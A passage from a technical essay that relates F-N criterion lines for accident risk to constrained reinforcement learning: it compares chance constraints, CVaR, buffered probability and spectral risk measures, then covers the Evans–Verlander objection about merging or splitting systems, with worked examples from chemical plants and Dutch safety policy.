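Most of the reward lost under the line is due to its limit on single deaths. The convex order protects against the large accident just as well and lowers the reward by only 1.67 from the unconstrained 12. The line lowers it by a further 3.8. Whether that further loss is worth accepting depends on how much the regulator cares about single deaths. The plant kills one person every 24 years under the convex order and, apart from the large accident, about one every 100 years under the line.

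The shares are long-run averages, so a regulator should ask how the plant achieves them. A plant that runs mode B for one year in six has the right average, but during that year its 1,000-death accident is six times as frequent as the line permits. A plant that chooses a mode at random each day, with the probabilities in the table, has the same average without concentrating the risk in one year. The two schedules are equivalent in the linear program, which contains only long-run averages. The policy recovered from the shares is the random one, so the designer has to make sure that nobody replaces it with a rota for convenience.

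### What the prices mean

Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier. If the limit on accidents with one or more deaths rose by 0.001 a year, the plant could move 2% of its time from mode C to mode A and earn 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 more, so the multiplier for that limit is 0.12/0.001 = 120. The multiplier for the limit on 1,000-death accidents is about 133,200.

An accident with 1,000 deaths counts against both limits, so its total price is about 133,300, while an accident with one death costs 120. Once the plant pays these prices, all three modes are equally attractive:

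- Mode A earns 10 − 0.05 × 120 = 4
- Mode B earns 12 − 0.00006 × 133,333 = 4
- Mode C earns 4

This is why the best policy can mix them.

Haskell and Jain obtain the same kind of result in general form. The dual of their program, the companion problem whose solution gives the penalties for the limits, contains a function u, and the optimal policy behaves as if its reward were r(s, a) + u(z(s, a)). They use dominance because choosing one utility function for a decision maker takes a great deal of information, but solving the program produces one anyway. Under the weaker order, the penalty must be a convex function of harm, and in the example it is zero up to 999 deaths and 33,333 at 1,000. First-order limits only require the penalty to be nondecreasing, as Dai and colleagues state for the general case. With limits at 1 and 1,000 deaths, the penalty is 120 for any accident with 1 to 999 deaths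 and 133,333 from 1,000 upwards. If an operator added a mode with a 999-death accident to the model, but no limit at 999, that accident would carry a very small penalty.

The penalties on accident frequency are λ₁ = 120 and λ₁ + λ₂ = 133,333, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the multipliers. They come from the equations 10 − 0.05λ₁ = 4 and 12 − 0.00006(λ₁ + λ₂) = 4, not from a judgement about harm. Neither equation contains L or α, so the penalties stay the same if the regulator replaces the line 0.01/n with 0.01/n². The limit on 1,000-death accidents then falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, and the plant runs mode B for only an hour and a half a year. The reward falls by 1.33, which is λ₂ (about 133,200) times the reduction in the limit.

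The prices change when the alternatives change. If mode B earned 20 instead of 12, the price of its accident would double to about 267,000, although the accident would kill no more people. A high price means that the plant would profit from taking the risk. The prices also change when the limit moves far enough for the plant to use a different set of modes. With a line six times higher, the plant could run mode B all year and both prices would be zero.

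Høj's equivalence between the slope of a line and the exponent of a disutility function therefore does not carry over to the penalty weights that a constrained policy gives to accidents of different sizes. An exponent of 2 makes one accident with 1,000 deaths as bad as a million accidents with one death. In the example, under both lines, the solver gives it only about 1,100 times the weight of an accident with one death, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.015. Under a criterion line, the weights adjust to keep the frequencies within fixed limits, whereas a weighted budget fixes the ratio of the weights and lets the frequencies adjust.

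A designer who thinks that large accidents are worse than their death counts suggest has to include that judgment in the reward. Suppose the reward for mode B includes a penalty of 50,000 for each 1,000-death accident. Mode B then earns 9 instead of 12, and the further penalty that the limits add falls to 83,333, but the shares of time stay the same. No penalty below 133,333 changes those shares, and any penalty above it removes mode B from the policy. The line still helps below that threshold as a safeguard against a penalty that is too low, but it has no effect above the threshold because the penalty alone keeps the plant out of mode B.

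### Policies too large for a table

The linear program has one unknown for each state-action pair. That suits a plant with a few hundred operating conditions, but a controller that works from camera images has far too many states to list.

Haskell and Jain suggest approximating the unknown prices and values with a small number of chosen functions, then checking the program's inequalities on a random sample of state-action pairs. They quote a theorem by de Farias and Van Roy that gives a sufficient sample size. With 100 unknowns, about 286,000 sampled pairs ensure, with 99% probability, that the solution violates the inequalities on at most 1% of pairs. That 1% is measured under the distribution from which the designer samples. Pairs that can lead to a catastrophe may make up far less than 1% of those that occur in ordinary operation, so a designer should sample them more often than they occur.

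Dai and colleagues propose a method for decisions that depend on adjustable parameters, such as those of a neural network. Their solver draws a batch of sample outcomes and compares it with a batch from the benchmark. It finds the thresholds at which the samples break the dominance limit, builds a penalty function from steps at those thresholds, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalized total. The solver replaces each step with a smooth curve because a step is flat almost everywhere and so doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters.

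Applied to an F-N line, this procedure has a weakness in the way it measures violations. Dai and colleagues choose the threshold with the largest difference between the two distributions, and Cen and colleagues measure the degree of dominance in the same way. A system with 0.075 single deaths a year exceeds the line 0.01/n by 0.065. A system with 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year that kill 1,000 people exceeds it by 0.000065. Both are 7.5 times over the line, but an algorithm that looks at differences treats the first violation as a thousand times larger. Evans and Høj's measure v, the largest ratio of the curve to the line, treats them equally. The designer can build it into the program by dividing each limit by its own value:

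H · Σ μ(s, a) pₙ(s, a) / C(n) ≤ 1.

This does not change which policies comply. It changes which violation the algorithm corrects first.

An accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year appears on average once in 100,000 simulated years, so nearly every batch contains none and the solver detects no violation at that size. The designer can instead count the estimated probability pₙ(s, a) toward the limit at every step, whether or not an accident happens. The algorithm then receives a signal about rare accidents from ordinary operation, but the policy may exceed the limit if the estimates are too low.

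## Constraints on total harm: chance constraints and CVaR

An exceedance constraint limits how often single accidents of at least a given size happen. Most safe reinforcement learning methods for rare, severe harm instead limit the total harm over an episode or a year. Ten accidents with one death each and one accident with ten deaths have the same total, so a limit on the total does not distinguish them. The derivations and figures below without a cited source are elementary and unpublished.

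### Single accidents and yearly totals

Insurers against natural catastrophes use two loss curves. Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, defines the occurrence curve as the probability that the largest loss of the year exceeds a given amount, and the aggregate curve as the probability that the sum of the year's losses does. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, illustrate the difference with four invented years. Two years have one loss of 100 each, one has no loss, and one has losses of 500 and 300. The occurrence probability at 500 is zero because no single loss exceeds 500, but the aggregate probability is 25% because one year's losses total 800. The curves are identical only if two losses can never fall in the same year.

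An F-N curve can be converted to an occurrence curve. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the probability that at least one accident in a year kills n or more people is 1 − exp(−F(n)). Homer and Li give this conversion for insured losses.

For a single plant, the aggregate curve is almost the same too. Suppose a plant's F-N curve follows 0.01/n up to 1,000 deaths. The plant would then have two accidents in the same year about once in 20,000 years. Those years make the yearly total more likely to reach n than a single accident is, but by less than 0.3% at every n.

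Suppose one learned controller runs 1,000 plants, and each has a single-death accident once in 200 years on average. No accident kills ten people, so F(10) is zero. But the fleet averages five deaths a year, and the probability of ten or more deaths in a year is 3.2%.

Yearly totals also reflect whether accidents have a common cause. Suppose that once in 100 years a faulty software update causes 50 separate single-death accidents across the fleet, and that there are no other accidents. The F-N curve is the same as for a fleet with one unrelated death every two years, but the probability of 50 or more deaths in a year is 1 in 100 for the first fleet and practically zero for the second. A limit on yearly totals would penalise the faulty update, but it would also penalise ten unrelated deaths in the same year, which few people would call a catastrophe.

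The total annual loss is the natural quantity for an insurer to limit, because the company pays all of the year's claims from the same capital. According to *Rapidly bounding the exceedance probabilities of high aggregate losses* (2015), one aim of the European Union's Solvency II directive is to limit the probability that an insurer's annual loss exceeds its capital, which is a chance constraint on a yearly total. The criterion lines for hazardous sites apply to single accidents, so replacing one kind of limit with the other changes the rule.

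### Lu and Yi's formulation

In Lu and Yi's notation, the policy must satisfy

P(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

for every triple of cost function c, budget d and allowed probability δ. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so a designer would divide the number of deaths by the largest possible number. The cost is also a fixed number for each state and action, so the state has to record when an accident has happened.

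The discount factor γ distorts yearly totals. With γ = 0.9999 per hour, a death in the last hour of the year counts as 0.42 of a death, and deaths in later years still count a little. For a yearly limit, the designer can drop the discount and end the calculation after 8,760 hours. The rest of the method stays the same.

The policy needs to know how much of the budget remains. Lu and Yi therefore give it the remaining budget b and the time h as well as the state. Each step's cost reduces b. Once the budget is overspent, b takes the value −1 and stays there. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the budget is overspent by the end, starting from state s with budget b at time h. It satisfies a recursion that the solver works through backwards:

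q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, h + 1), over all next states s′.

Here a is the action the policy takes and b′ is the budget left after that step. At the end, q is 1 if b = −1 and 0 otherwise.

A two-step example shows how this works. A risky action has a 10% chance of causing one death, a safe action has none, and the limit allows one death in total. Suppose the policy takes the risky action in both steps:

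- In the second step, q is 0.1 if the first step caused a death, because a second death would overspend the budget. It is 0 if the first step caused no death.
- In the first step, q is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01.

A policy that conditions on the remaining budget can do better by taking the risky action once, then again only if nobody has died. It takes the action 1.9 times on average, with zero violation probability. A policy that does not condition on the budget can take the action only once if its violation probability must also be zero.

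The same feature is a drawback once b is −1. The constraint is already broken and further deaths cannot break it again, so until the next episode begins it does not discourage a reward-maximising policy from causing accidents. An exceedance constraint still does, because every further accident adds to the frequency.

Discounted costs can leave any fractional amount in the budget, so Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up, and set aside an allowance for costs after the last step. The rounding can make the method reject a safe policy but not accept an unsafe one.

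### Unknown probabilities

The recursion assumes that the transition probabilities P are known. When they are not, Lu and Yi sample next states for every pair of state and action, and form the set of all transition probabilities that fit the sample reasonably well. The recursion then uses the worst of these at every step. This gives an upper bound on the violation probability that holds for all policies at once, including one the designer picks after looking at the data. The set includes models that give some probability to events absent from the sample, which matters for accidents that nobody has seen.

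Lu and Yi's formula needs a very large number of samples to meet a strict limit on accidents. A plant might have 600 state-action pairs, hourly steps and at most two possible next states for each pair. At 95% confidence, after a million accident-free samples of every pair, the formula still allows an accident probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about 18% a year. Bringing this below HSE's 1 in 5,000 a year would take about 1.3 billion accident-free samples of each pair, which is about 150,000 years of operation for each pair.

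Lu and Yi prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow with the inverse square of the margin between the policy's violation probability and the limit. Their worst cases have violation probabilities between a fifth and a quarter, so the proof does not show that this many samples are needed when accidents are rare.

They also give a method that needs no model. It adjusts the policy using simulated episodes, then tests the result on fresh ones. It accepts the policy only if the test shows a sufficient margin, and otherwise reports that the question is unresolved. For a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, the margin they use can be at most 1 in 10,000, which requires about 740 million fresh simulated years under their formula. The formula uses a general inequality that ignores how rare the event is. An accepted policy is safe with high probability, but it may be far from the best safe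 policy.

### Solving the problem exactly

Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random, is NP-hard even when the probabilities are known. This means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They turn the knapsack problem into a controller's problem. At each step the controller either skips an item or takes it, which adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost. The knapsack's capacity is the safety budget. An exact solver for the controller's problem would therefore also solve every knapsack problem.

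Deaths are an easier case if the controller may choose actions at random. If the state includes the time and the number of deaths so far in the year, each state and action has a fixed probability that the total reaches 50 in that step. The probability of 50 or more deaths in the year is then linear in the occupancy measure over the enlarged state, and the problem is again a linear program, like the one for the criterion line. But a plant with 300 operating conditions, hourly steps and totals up to 1,000 has about 2.6 billion combinations of condition, total and hour. The exceedance constraints need only the 300 conditions, as long as each accident ends within one step.

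### A ladder of thresholds

The triples can all use the same cost, the number of deaths. A designer can then set a probability for each of several thresholds, such as 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 deaths, so that the constraints together follow the criterion line. Insurers already use similar sets of limits. *Modern Computational Methods in Reinsurance Optimization* (2025) describes limits on a portfolio's aggregate losses, typically at the 5-, 10- and 50-year levels, together with a limit on single events, generally at the 200-year level.

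A separate remaining budget for each of the four thresholds would give 11 × 51 × 101 × 1,001 combinations, or about 57 million. One running total contains the same information in only 1,001 values.

The criterion line C(n) gives allowed probabilities of 1 − exp(−C(n)T), where T is the episode length in years. The table uses C(n) = 0.01/n.

| Deaths n | Line, per year | Episode of a day | Episode of a year | Episode of 30 years |
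|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00995 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

A policy that meets the ladder also meets the line at each threshold, because the total is never smaller than the largest accident. The reverse need not hold. In the fleet with five single-death accidents a year, the probability of ten or more deaths is effectively zero in a day, 3.2% in a year and almost 100% in 30 years. Lengthening the episode therefore turns a chance constraint from something close to a limit on single accidents into a limit on accumulated harm. Someone has to choose the length, and a criterion line provides no basis for the choice.

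A ladder also reduces the problem of the overspent budget, because the limit at 50 deaths still applies after 10 deaths. Once deaths pass the top threshold, though, nothing in the ladder restrains the policy for the rest of the episode.

### CVaR on a criterion line

CVaR is the average over a given worst fraction of outcomes, so unlike a chance constraint, it depends on the size of the worst accidents. We can relate it to a criterion line by assuming that at most one accident happens in a year, so that the yearly total is the size of that accident.

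A line with slope −α describes the tail of a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with a few very large values. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, use the fact that the part of a Pareto distribution above any threshold is another Pareto distribution with the same exponent, starting at that threshold. Its average is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, so with a slope of −2, accidents that kill n or more people kill 2n on average. With a slope of −1, the average is infinite.

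Real accidents have a largest possible size. With a slope of −1 and a cap of m deaths, the average is found by adding up the line beyond n and dividing by the frequency at n:

CVaR = n (1 + 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/m), or about n (1 + ln(m/n)).

HSE's criterion point is 50 or more deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. With a cap of 1,000 deaths, the formula gives 50 × (1 + 3.0), so a risk exactly on the line averages about 200 deaths in its worst 1 in 5,000 years.

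| Threshold n | Slope −1, cap 1,000 | Slope −1, cap 10,000 | Slope −2, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 79 | 20 |
| 50 | 199 | 314 | 100 |
| 100 | 330 | 560 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,302 | 2,000 |

These figures do not depend on L, because moving the line up or down changes how often the bad years happen but not their average size beyond a given threshold. At slope −1, every tenfold increase in the cap adds about 115 deaths to the figure at HSE's point. A regulator that sets a CVaR limit from such a line therefore has to agree with the operator on the worst accident that could happen.

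### A limit at the threshold, or a limit at the line's own CVaR

A designer could require the CVaR over the worst 1 in 5,000 years to stay below 50 deaths. This is stricter than the line. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) explains that any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint with the same threshold and probability. A system on the line has a CVaR of about 200 deaths at this probability, so it exceeds the limit by a factor of four.

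A single CVaR limit at HSE's point enforces the whole line with slope −1 above that point. If the worst 1 in 5,000 years have fewer than 50 deaths on average, they contribute fewer than 50/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year. Accidents with m or more deaths, for any m ≥ 50, happen only in those years, so Markov's inequality gives F(m) < 0.01/m.

If the designer sets such a limit at every n, from one death upwards, the limit at n = 1 requires the worst 1 in 100 years to average less than one death. Fewer than 1 year in 100 can then have an accident, so the requirement amounts to fewer than 0.01 expected deaths a year. On a line with slope −1, a system that meets this requirement also meets the limit at every other n, so this use of CVaR is the same as an expected-fatality budget of 0.01 a year. A system on the line has 7.5 times that many expected deaths. On a line with slope −2, an F-N curve parallel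 to the line would have to lie about four times below it to meet the limit at every n.

The other use is to require that the system's CVaR be no higher than the line's, whatever fraction of the worst years is averaged. This is second-order dominance, which is a looser requirement than staying under the line itself. If there is at most one accident a year, comparing individual accidents gives the same result as comparing yearly totals. The table compares the two uses for the line 0.01/n up to 1,000 deaths.

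| Limit | Single deaths only, per year | 1,000-death accidents only, per year | Curve parallel to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line itself | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Up to the line |
| CVaR below n at every n | Below 0.01 | Below 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Below 0.13 of the line |
| CVaR no higher than the line's at every level | 0.075 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Up to the line |

Matching the line's CVaR at only one level is dangerous. If the designer limits the CVaR over the worst 1 in 5,000 years to 199 deaths and sets no other limit, accidents with 1,000 deaths may happen four times as often as the line allows. Even a plant that killed 199 people every year would comply, because its worst years would average 199 deaths.

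The looser use is also easier to compute. CVaR over the worst fraction ε of years is the smallest value, over all γ, of

γ + E[(D − γ)₊]/ε,

where D is the year's deaths and (x)₊ is the larger of x and 0. Norton and colleagues explain that a limit of this kind often leads to convex or linear programming. That is true for an investor, whose choice changes the loss in each scenario. A policy changes the probabilities of the scenarios, and the CVaR limit is then linear only once γ is fixed. For a limit of 50 deaths, a designer can solve one linear program for each whole number γ from 0 to 49 and keep the best policy. Limits at several levels multiply the number of programs. Second-order dominance avoids the search because it requires the inequality for every γ anyway.

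Tangri and Calliess propose a still stricter substitute, which uses only the mean μ and the variance σ² of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding a limit ℓ from those two numbers, and the policy satisfies the chance constraint if μ ≤ ℓ and

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

They recommend it because estimates of rare violations and of CVaR become unstable when ε is small, since very few simulated episodes fall in the tail. The three-accident plant shows what the substitute costs at HSE's point:

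- Its probability of a year with more than 50 deaths is 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ that the point allows.
- Its CVaR over the worst 1 in 5,000 years is 29 deaths, below 50.
- Its variance is 0.855, so the left side of the Cantelli condition is about 4,270 and the right side about 2,500. The plant fails.

A plant whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people would have to make that accident 20 times rarer than the line requires. If a line has slope −2 and no cap on the number of deaths, the variance of that number is infinite, so no system on the line can meet the condition.

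### Buffered probability

A regulator using a criterion line starts with a number of deaths and wants to limit a probability. CVaR instead takes a fixed probability and gives a number of deaths. The buffered probability of exceedance inverts CVaR to give a probability. For a threshold of x deaths, it is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, that average exactly x deaths.

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Johannes Royset introduced the inverse of CVaR for the design of structures. According to *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018), they reasoned that a quantile and a probability are inverses of each other and CVaR improves on the quantile, so the inverse of CVaR may improve on the probability.

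For the three-accident plant, the 20 toxic clouds in a million years kill 200 people on average. Adding 75 of the fires, which kill 10 people each, lowers the average to 50. The buffered probability of 50 deaths is therefore 95 in a million, compared with an ordinary probability of 20 in a million. The plant would meet a limit of 200 in a million under either measure.

The buffered probability is never below the ordinary one, and the formula from Norton and colleagues gives the ratio between them along a whole line. On a line with slope −2, the buffered probability is four times the ordinary one at every large enough threshold, so a curve parallel to that line has to lie a factor of four below it. On the line 0.01/n with a cap of 1,000 deaths, the buffered probability is 5.7 times the ordinary one at 50 deaths.

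A limit on the buffered probability of 50 deaths and a limit of 50 on the corresponding CVaR accept the same policies. A regulator can compare the buffered probability, unlike the CVaR, directly with a criterion line. But an operator who reports it as an ordinary frequency will seem several times more dangerous than an equally safe neighbour who reports F(50).

### Spectral risk measures

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, a designer could give half the weight to the worst 1 in 100 years and half to the worst 1 in 5,000. A system on the line 0.01/n, with a cap of 1,000 deaths, has CVaRs of 7.5 and 199 deaths at these levels, so its spectral risk is 103 deaths.

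With these weights, a death in the worst 0.02% of years counts 51 times as much as a death in the rest of the worst 1%. Unlike a disutility function u(n), the weights depend on how a year ranks among the system's own years. If a system has only single-death accidents, some of those deaths still receive the highest weight, because they occur in its worst years.

A limit on a spectral measure is a single number, so it allows trade-offs between levels, as a weighted risk integral does. If the limit is 103, a system whose only accident kills 1,000 people may have that accident four times as often as the line allows. A policy whose CVaR is no higher than the line's at every level meets every spectral limit derived from the line. The converse also holds, because CVaR at any single level is itself a spectral measure. People who disagree about the weights can therefore agree on a policy that meets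 this dominance constraint.

### Limits that shift during the year

A CVaR limit set at the start of the year can conflict with the same limit recalculated later. Suppose the average number of deaths in the worst 1% of years may not exceed 10. A storm damages the plant in 1% of years. The operator can then shut the plant for repairs, which is safe, or keep it running, with a 20% chance of an accident that kills 40 people. The plant has no other accidents.

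When the operator calculates the risk in January, the worst 1% of possible years are those with a storm. Running after a storm causes an average of 0.2 × 40 = 8 deaths in those years, so the plan meets the limit. In June the storm comes, and the operator recalculates. Now 40 people die in the worst 1% of possible outcomes, so the same plan breaks the limit.

The reason is that the 1% applies to the whole year as seen from January. Once a storm has happened, the plant is already inside the worst 1%, and the January limit applies to the average over everything that could follow. A correct recursion therefore has to change the level as events unfold. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong et al., 2025) describes such a recursion for quantiles. At each step, the solver chooses a new level for every possible next state, and the probability-weighted average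 of the new levels may not exceed the old level. In the storm example, the 1% becomes 100% after a storm and 0% otherwise, and the average, 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 0%, is again 1%.

Recalculating does not always make the operator more careful. Suppose each half-year carries a 0.5% chance of an accident with 20 deaths. Over one half-year, the worst 1% of outcomes average 10 deaths, so an operator who starts each half-year with a fresh limit of 10 complies. Over the whole year, the worst 1% average 20 deaths, twice what a single yearly limit of 10 would allow.

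Chance constraints have the same difficulty. A 1% limit on the probability of 40 deaths in a year allows the operator in the storm example to keep running, because that probability is 0.2% in January, even though it rises to 20% after the storm.

To keep to the January limit, the designer can fix γ in the CVaR formula at the start of the year and store the running number of deaths in the state. The limit then becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint on the deaths beyond γ, and the January plan determines the policy for June. This works only if nobody solves the problem again in June, which could be hard to justify to people who live near a damaged plant. A limit on long-run accident frequency avoids the conflict if the plant always returns to normal operation eventually. Running after storms causes an accident with 40 deaths 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years, whether the operator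 does the calculation in January or June.

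## Merging and splitting systems: the Evans–Verlander objection

In the storm example, the same CVaR limit gives different verdicts in January and June. Evans and Verlander found a comparable fault in the F-N criterion line. A regulator who applies it can reject two systems when assessing them separately but accept them when assessing them as one. This matters for a learned policy that runs many plants or vehicles, because someone must decide whether the limit applies to each of them or to all of them together. Calculations without a named source are elementary and unpublished.

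### A verdict from one point on the curve

A regulator who uses the measure v to choose between designs picks the one whose largest ratio to the criterion line is smallest. This is a minimax rule. Minimax rules usually guard against the worst state of the world, but this one guards against the accident size at which the system compares worst with the line.

The rest of the curve does not affect the verdict. The three-accident plant has v = 0.552 against the line 0.01/n, which comes from F(1). Halving the toxic cloud's frequency would cut expected fatalities by a seventh, from 0.014 to 0.012 a year, but would lower v only to 0.551. Evans and Verlander thought the rule's inconsistency was more serious than its insensitivity to the rest of the curve.

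### Two systems over the limit can pass together

Evans and Høj restate the proof for two engineering systems. Consistency requires the combined system to be tolerable if both are tolerable separately, intolerable if both are intolerable, and just tolerable if both are just tolerable. The limit for the combined system is the sum of the separate limits. For example, a regulator who accepts one expected death a year from each of two plants accepts two a year from the pair.

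Evans and Verlander's example uses the line C(n) = 1/n for each system. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and system 2 has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Both just touch the line, since 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1. When the systems are merged, the limit is 2/n and F(10) is 0.11, so the ratio of F to the limit is 0.11 × 10/2 = 0.55 at 10 deaths. At 100 deaths it is 0.5. Merging therefore lowers v from 1 to 0.55, although no accident has become rarer.

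This proves the inconsistency, but it may not seem alarming because two tolerable systems still pass. A harder case arises if both accidents happen 1.5 times as often, so that each system exceeds its own limit by 50%.

| System | Multiple of its limit at 10 deaths | Multiple of its limit at 100 deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, limit 1/n | 1.5 | 0 | Fails |
| System 2, limit 1/n | 0.15 | 1.5 | Fails |
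| Both together, limit 2/n | 0.825 | 0.75 | Passes |

An F-N criterion line works like a committee in which each member judges one accident size and can veto any system. The member for 10 deaths vetoes system 1, and the member for 100 deaths vetoes system 2. If the two are merged into a single system, each of these members averages a frequency that is too high with one that is low enough and finds the result acceptable, so no one vetoes the merged system.

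If the combined limit is the sum of the separate limits, two systems that pass separately always pass together, because the combined ratio lies between the two separate ratios at every n.

Merging more systems can hide larger violations. If four systems cause accidents with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths respectively, each could exceed its own limit by a factor of 3.6 and the four together would still just meet the combined limit. For the line 0.01/n, with no accident above 1,000 deaths, the average factor cannot exceed 7.5, however many systems merge. By Markov's inequality, a system that reaches v times the line causes at least 0.01v expected deaths a year, and K systems that together pass the combined limit cause at most 0.075K. For the Dutch line between 10 and 1,000 deaths, the same argument with squared death counts gives an upper bound of about 10.

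### Why expected disutility adds up

The rule that Evans and Verlander prefer, minimising expected disutility Σ f(n)u(n), avoids the inconsistency. When two systems merge, their accident frequencies add, so their expected disutilities add too. If the thresholds also add, merging two systems that are each at their threshold gives a combined system at its threshold. With u(n) = n, each system in the original example causes one expected death a year, so the combined system causes two, which equals its limit. In the harder case, the combined system causes three expected deaths a year and fails.

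This does not stop a failing site from passing by merging with a safer one. If each site has a limit of one expected death a year, a site with 1.5 can merge with a site that has 0.5, and the pair will just meet its combined limit of two. The consistency conditions do not cover merging a passing system with a failing one, so expected disutility satisfies them and still allows this.

The sum also works only if harm is counted accident by accident. If the regulator instead scores each year by the square of its total deaths, and accidents happen independently, the expected scores are 11 for system 1 and 101 for system 2. These add up to 112, but the combined system scores 114 because both kinds of accident sometimes happen in the same year. The difference is small here but would be larger for a fleet with frequent accidents.

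*How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, explains why a criterion line generally can't give the same verdicts as a disutility function. Suppose a decision maker finds a plant just acceptable when it has an accident with 10 deaths at 0.01 a year and one with 100 deaths at 0.0001 a year. The tightest line around that plant's curve allows F(10) = 0.0101. The operator then eliminates the larger accident. If the decision maker's disutility is the square of the number of deaths, the smaller accident could happen 0.02 times a year and the plant would be no worse than before, but the line still allows only 0.0101. The two rules agree only if the decision maker thinks 100 deaths are no worse than 10, which Jongejan notes is hardly realistic.

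### What counts as the system

Whether a learned policy meets the criterion can depend on where the system boundary is drawn. In TU Delft's example, a car has a 10⁻⁵ yearly chance of causing a death. Suppose that one learned policy drives 10 million such cars. If each car is a system with the limit 0.01/n, each is 1,000 times below the limit for one death. If the same cars, on the same roads, are one system with that limit, their 100 deaths a year are 10,000 times above it.

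A regulator can attach the limit to the operator, whatever the operator's size, or make it grow with the number of sites. These choices reward opposite manoeuvres:

- With a fixed limit, splitting helps. The two original systems each pass the line 1/n, but one company that owned both would have v = 1.1 and fail. A site with three identical tanks and v = 3 passes if three companies own one tank each.
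- With a limit that grows with the number of sites, pooling helps. An operator whose sites fail at different accident sizes can ask the regulator to assess them together, as in the table above. Splitting never helps, because a group's v is never higher than that of its worst member.

Jongejan credits the point about splitting a plant into smaller legal entities to Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling (1996), *Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk*. For some years, a different Dutch rule discouraged such splits. The limit on the risk to one person also applied between neighbouring companies, so two newly split entities would almost certainly have broken it, and one would have had to close. The government dropped that provision in 2004, when a new decree on external safety took effect.

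Operators can also change the verdict without merging or splitting anything. According to Jongejan, Evans and Verlander showed that moving activities between two airlines could do this. Using the figures from the harder case, suppose one airline flies only small aircraft and has 0.15 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and the other flies only large aircraft and has 0.015 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Both exceed the line 1/n. If they exchange half their aircraft and routes, each has half of both risks, so v = 0.825 and both pass, although passengers face the same flights and accident risks as before.

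For a learned policy, a regulator could draw the system boundary around a vehicle, a site, the company that operates them, or the developer that supplies the same policy to many companies. A policy that keeps each site within its own limit also keeps the fleet within the sum of those limits, but a policy can meet the summed limit while exceeding the limit at one site. Pooling the limits therefore never lowers the best achievable reward and often raises it, which gives operators a financial reason to argue for a large boundary with a correspondingly higher limit. The boundary also determines whether deaths at several sites from a shared fault count as one accident or several.

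It is sometimes better to apply the line to a whole system than to each of its parts. The Dutch line for transporting dangerous goods is 0.01/n² a year for each kilometre of route. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes. Every kilometre of the first just meets the line, while one kilometre of the second exceeds it by a factor of five and the rest have little risk. If "little" means a tenth of the limit, the second route's total risk is 5 + 24 × 0.1 = 7.4 times the limit for one kilometre, compared with 25 times for the first. A regulator who checks each kilometre separately approves the first route and rejects the second, although the second causes fewer accidents of every size.

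A budget on expected deaths per kilometre would give the same verdicts, so the minimax rule does not cause that reversal. Switching to expected disutility would not help unless the regulator also applied it to the whole route. But a limit on the whole route would let a policy put all 25 allowances on one kilometre, and the people living there would face 25 times the risk that the per-kilometre line permits. Only a separate limit on the risk to each person would protect them.

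### Dividing a national limit

The Dutch flood defence committee instead set its limit, E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β, for the whole country, on the grounds that many locally acceptable developments could add up to a total risk society would not accept. That limit then has to be divided among the places where the activity happens.

TU Delft's formula divides the national limit equally among the sites, which is possible because the variances of independent sites add. With the values that match the Dutch industrial line, the national limit is 1/n² and each of the 1,000 sites has a limit of 0.001/n². For flood defences, TU Delft uses β = 0.1 instead of 0.03 and about 100 dike rings, which are areas protected by a closed ring of dikes or high ground. Each ring then has a limit of 0.11/n², about 110 times that of a chemical site. The larger β accounts for a factor of 11, and the smaller number of sites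 accounts for the remaining factor of 10.

Dividing the national limit equally among M sites works only while M stays the same. If every chemical site split into two companies and each new company kept the limit of 0.001/n², the limits would add up to 2/n², twice the original national limit. To prevent that, the regulator would have to recalculate the shares whenever the number of sites changed, so each owner's limit would depend on what other owners did.

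Jongejan thinks equal shares are wrong because reducing risk costs more at some sites than at others. Ideally, the shares would follow the marginal cost of risk reduction, but that would be expensive to estimate, so he proposes basing them on size instead. To measure size, he divides the quantity of each dangerous substance by its threshold in the European directive on major accidents, then adds up the results for each site or route.

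He works through an invented network of six road routes. The national limit is 1.5/n², the line of slope −2 that just touches the existing F-N curve for dangerous goods on Dutch roads. The busiest route carries 250,000 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas and 5,000 tonnes of chlorine a year. The thresholds for these substances are 200 and 25 tonnes. Dividing each quantity by its threshold and adding the results gives the route a size of 1,250 + 200 = 1,450. This is 36% of the network's total, so the route's limit is 0.54/n². The smallest route has 4% of the total and a limit of about 0.06/n².

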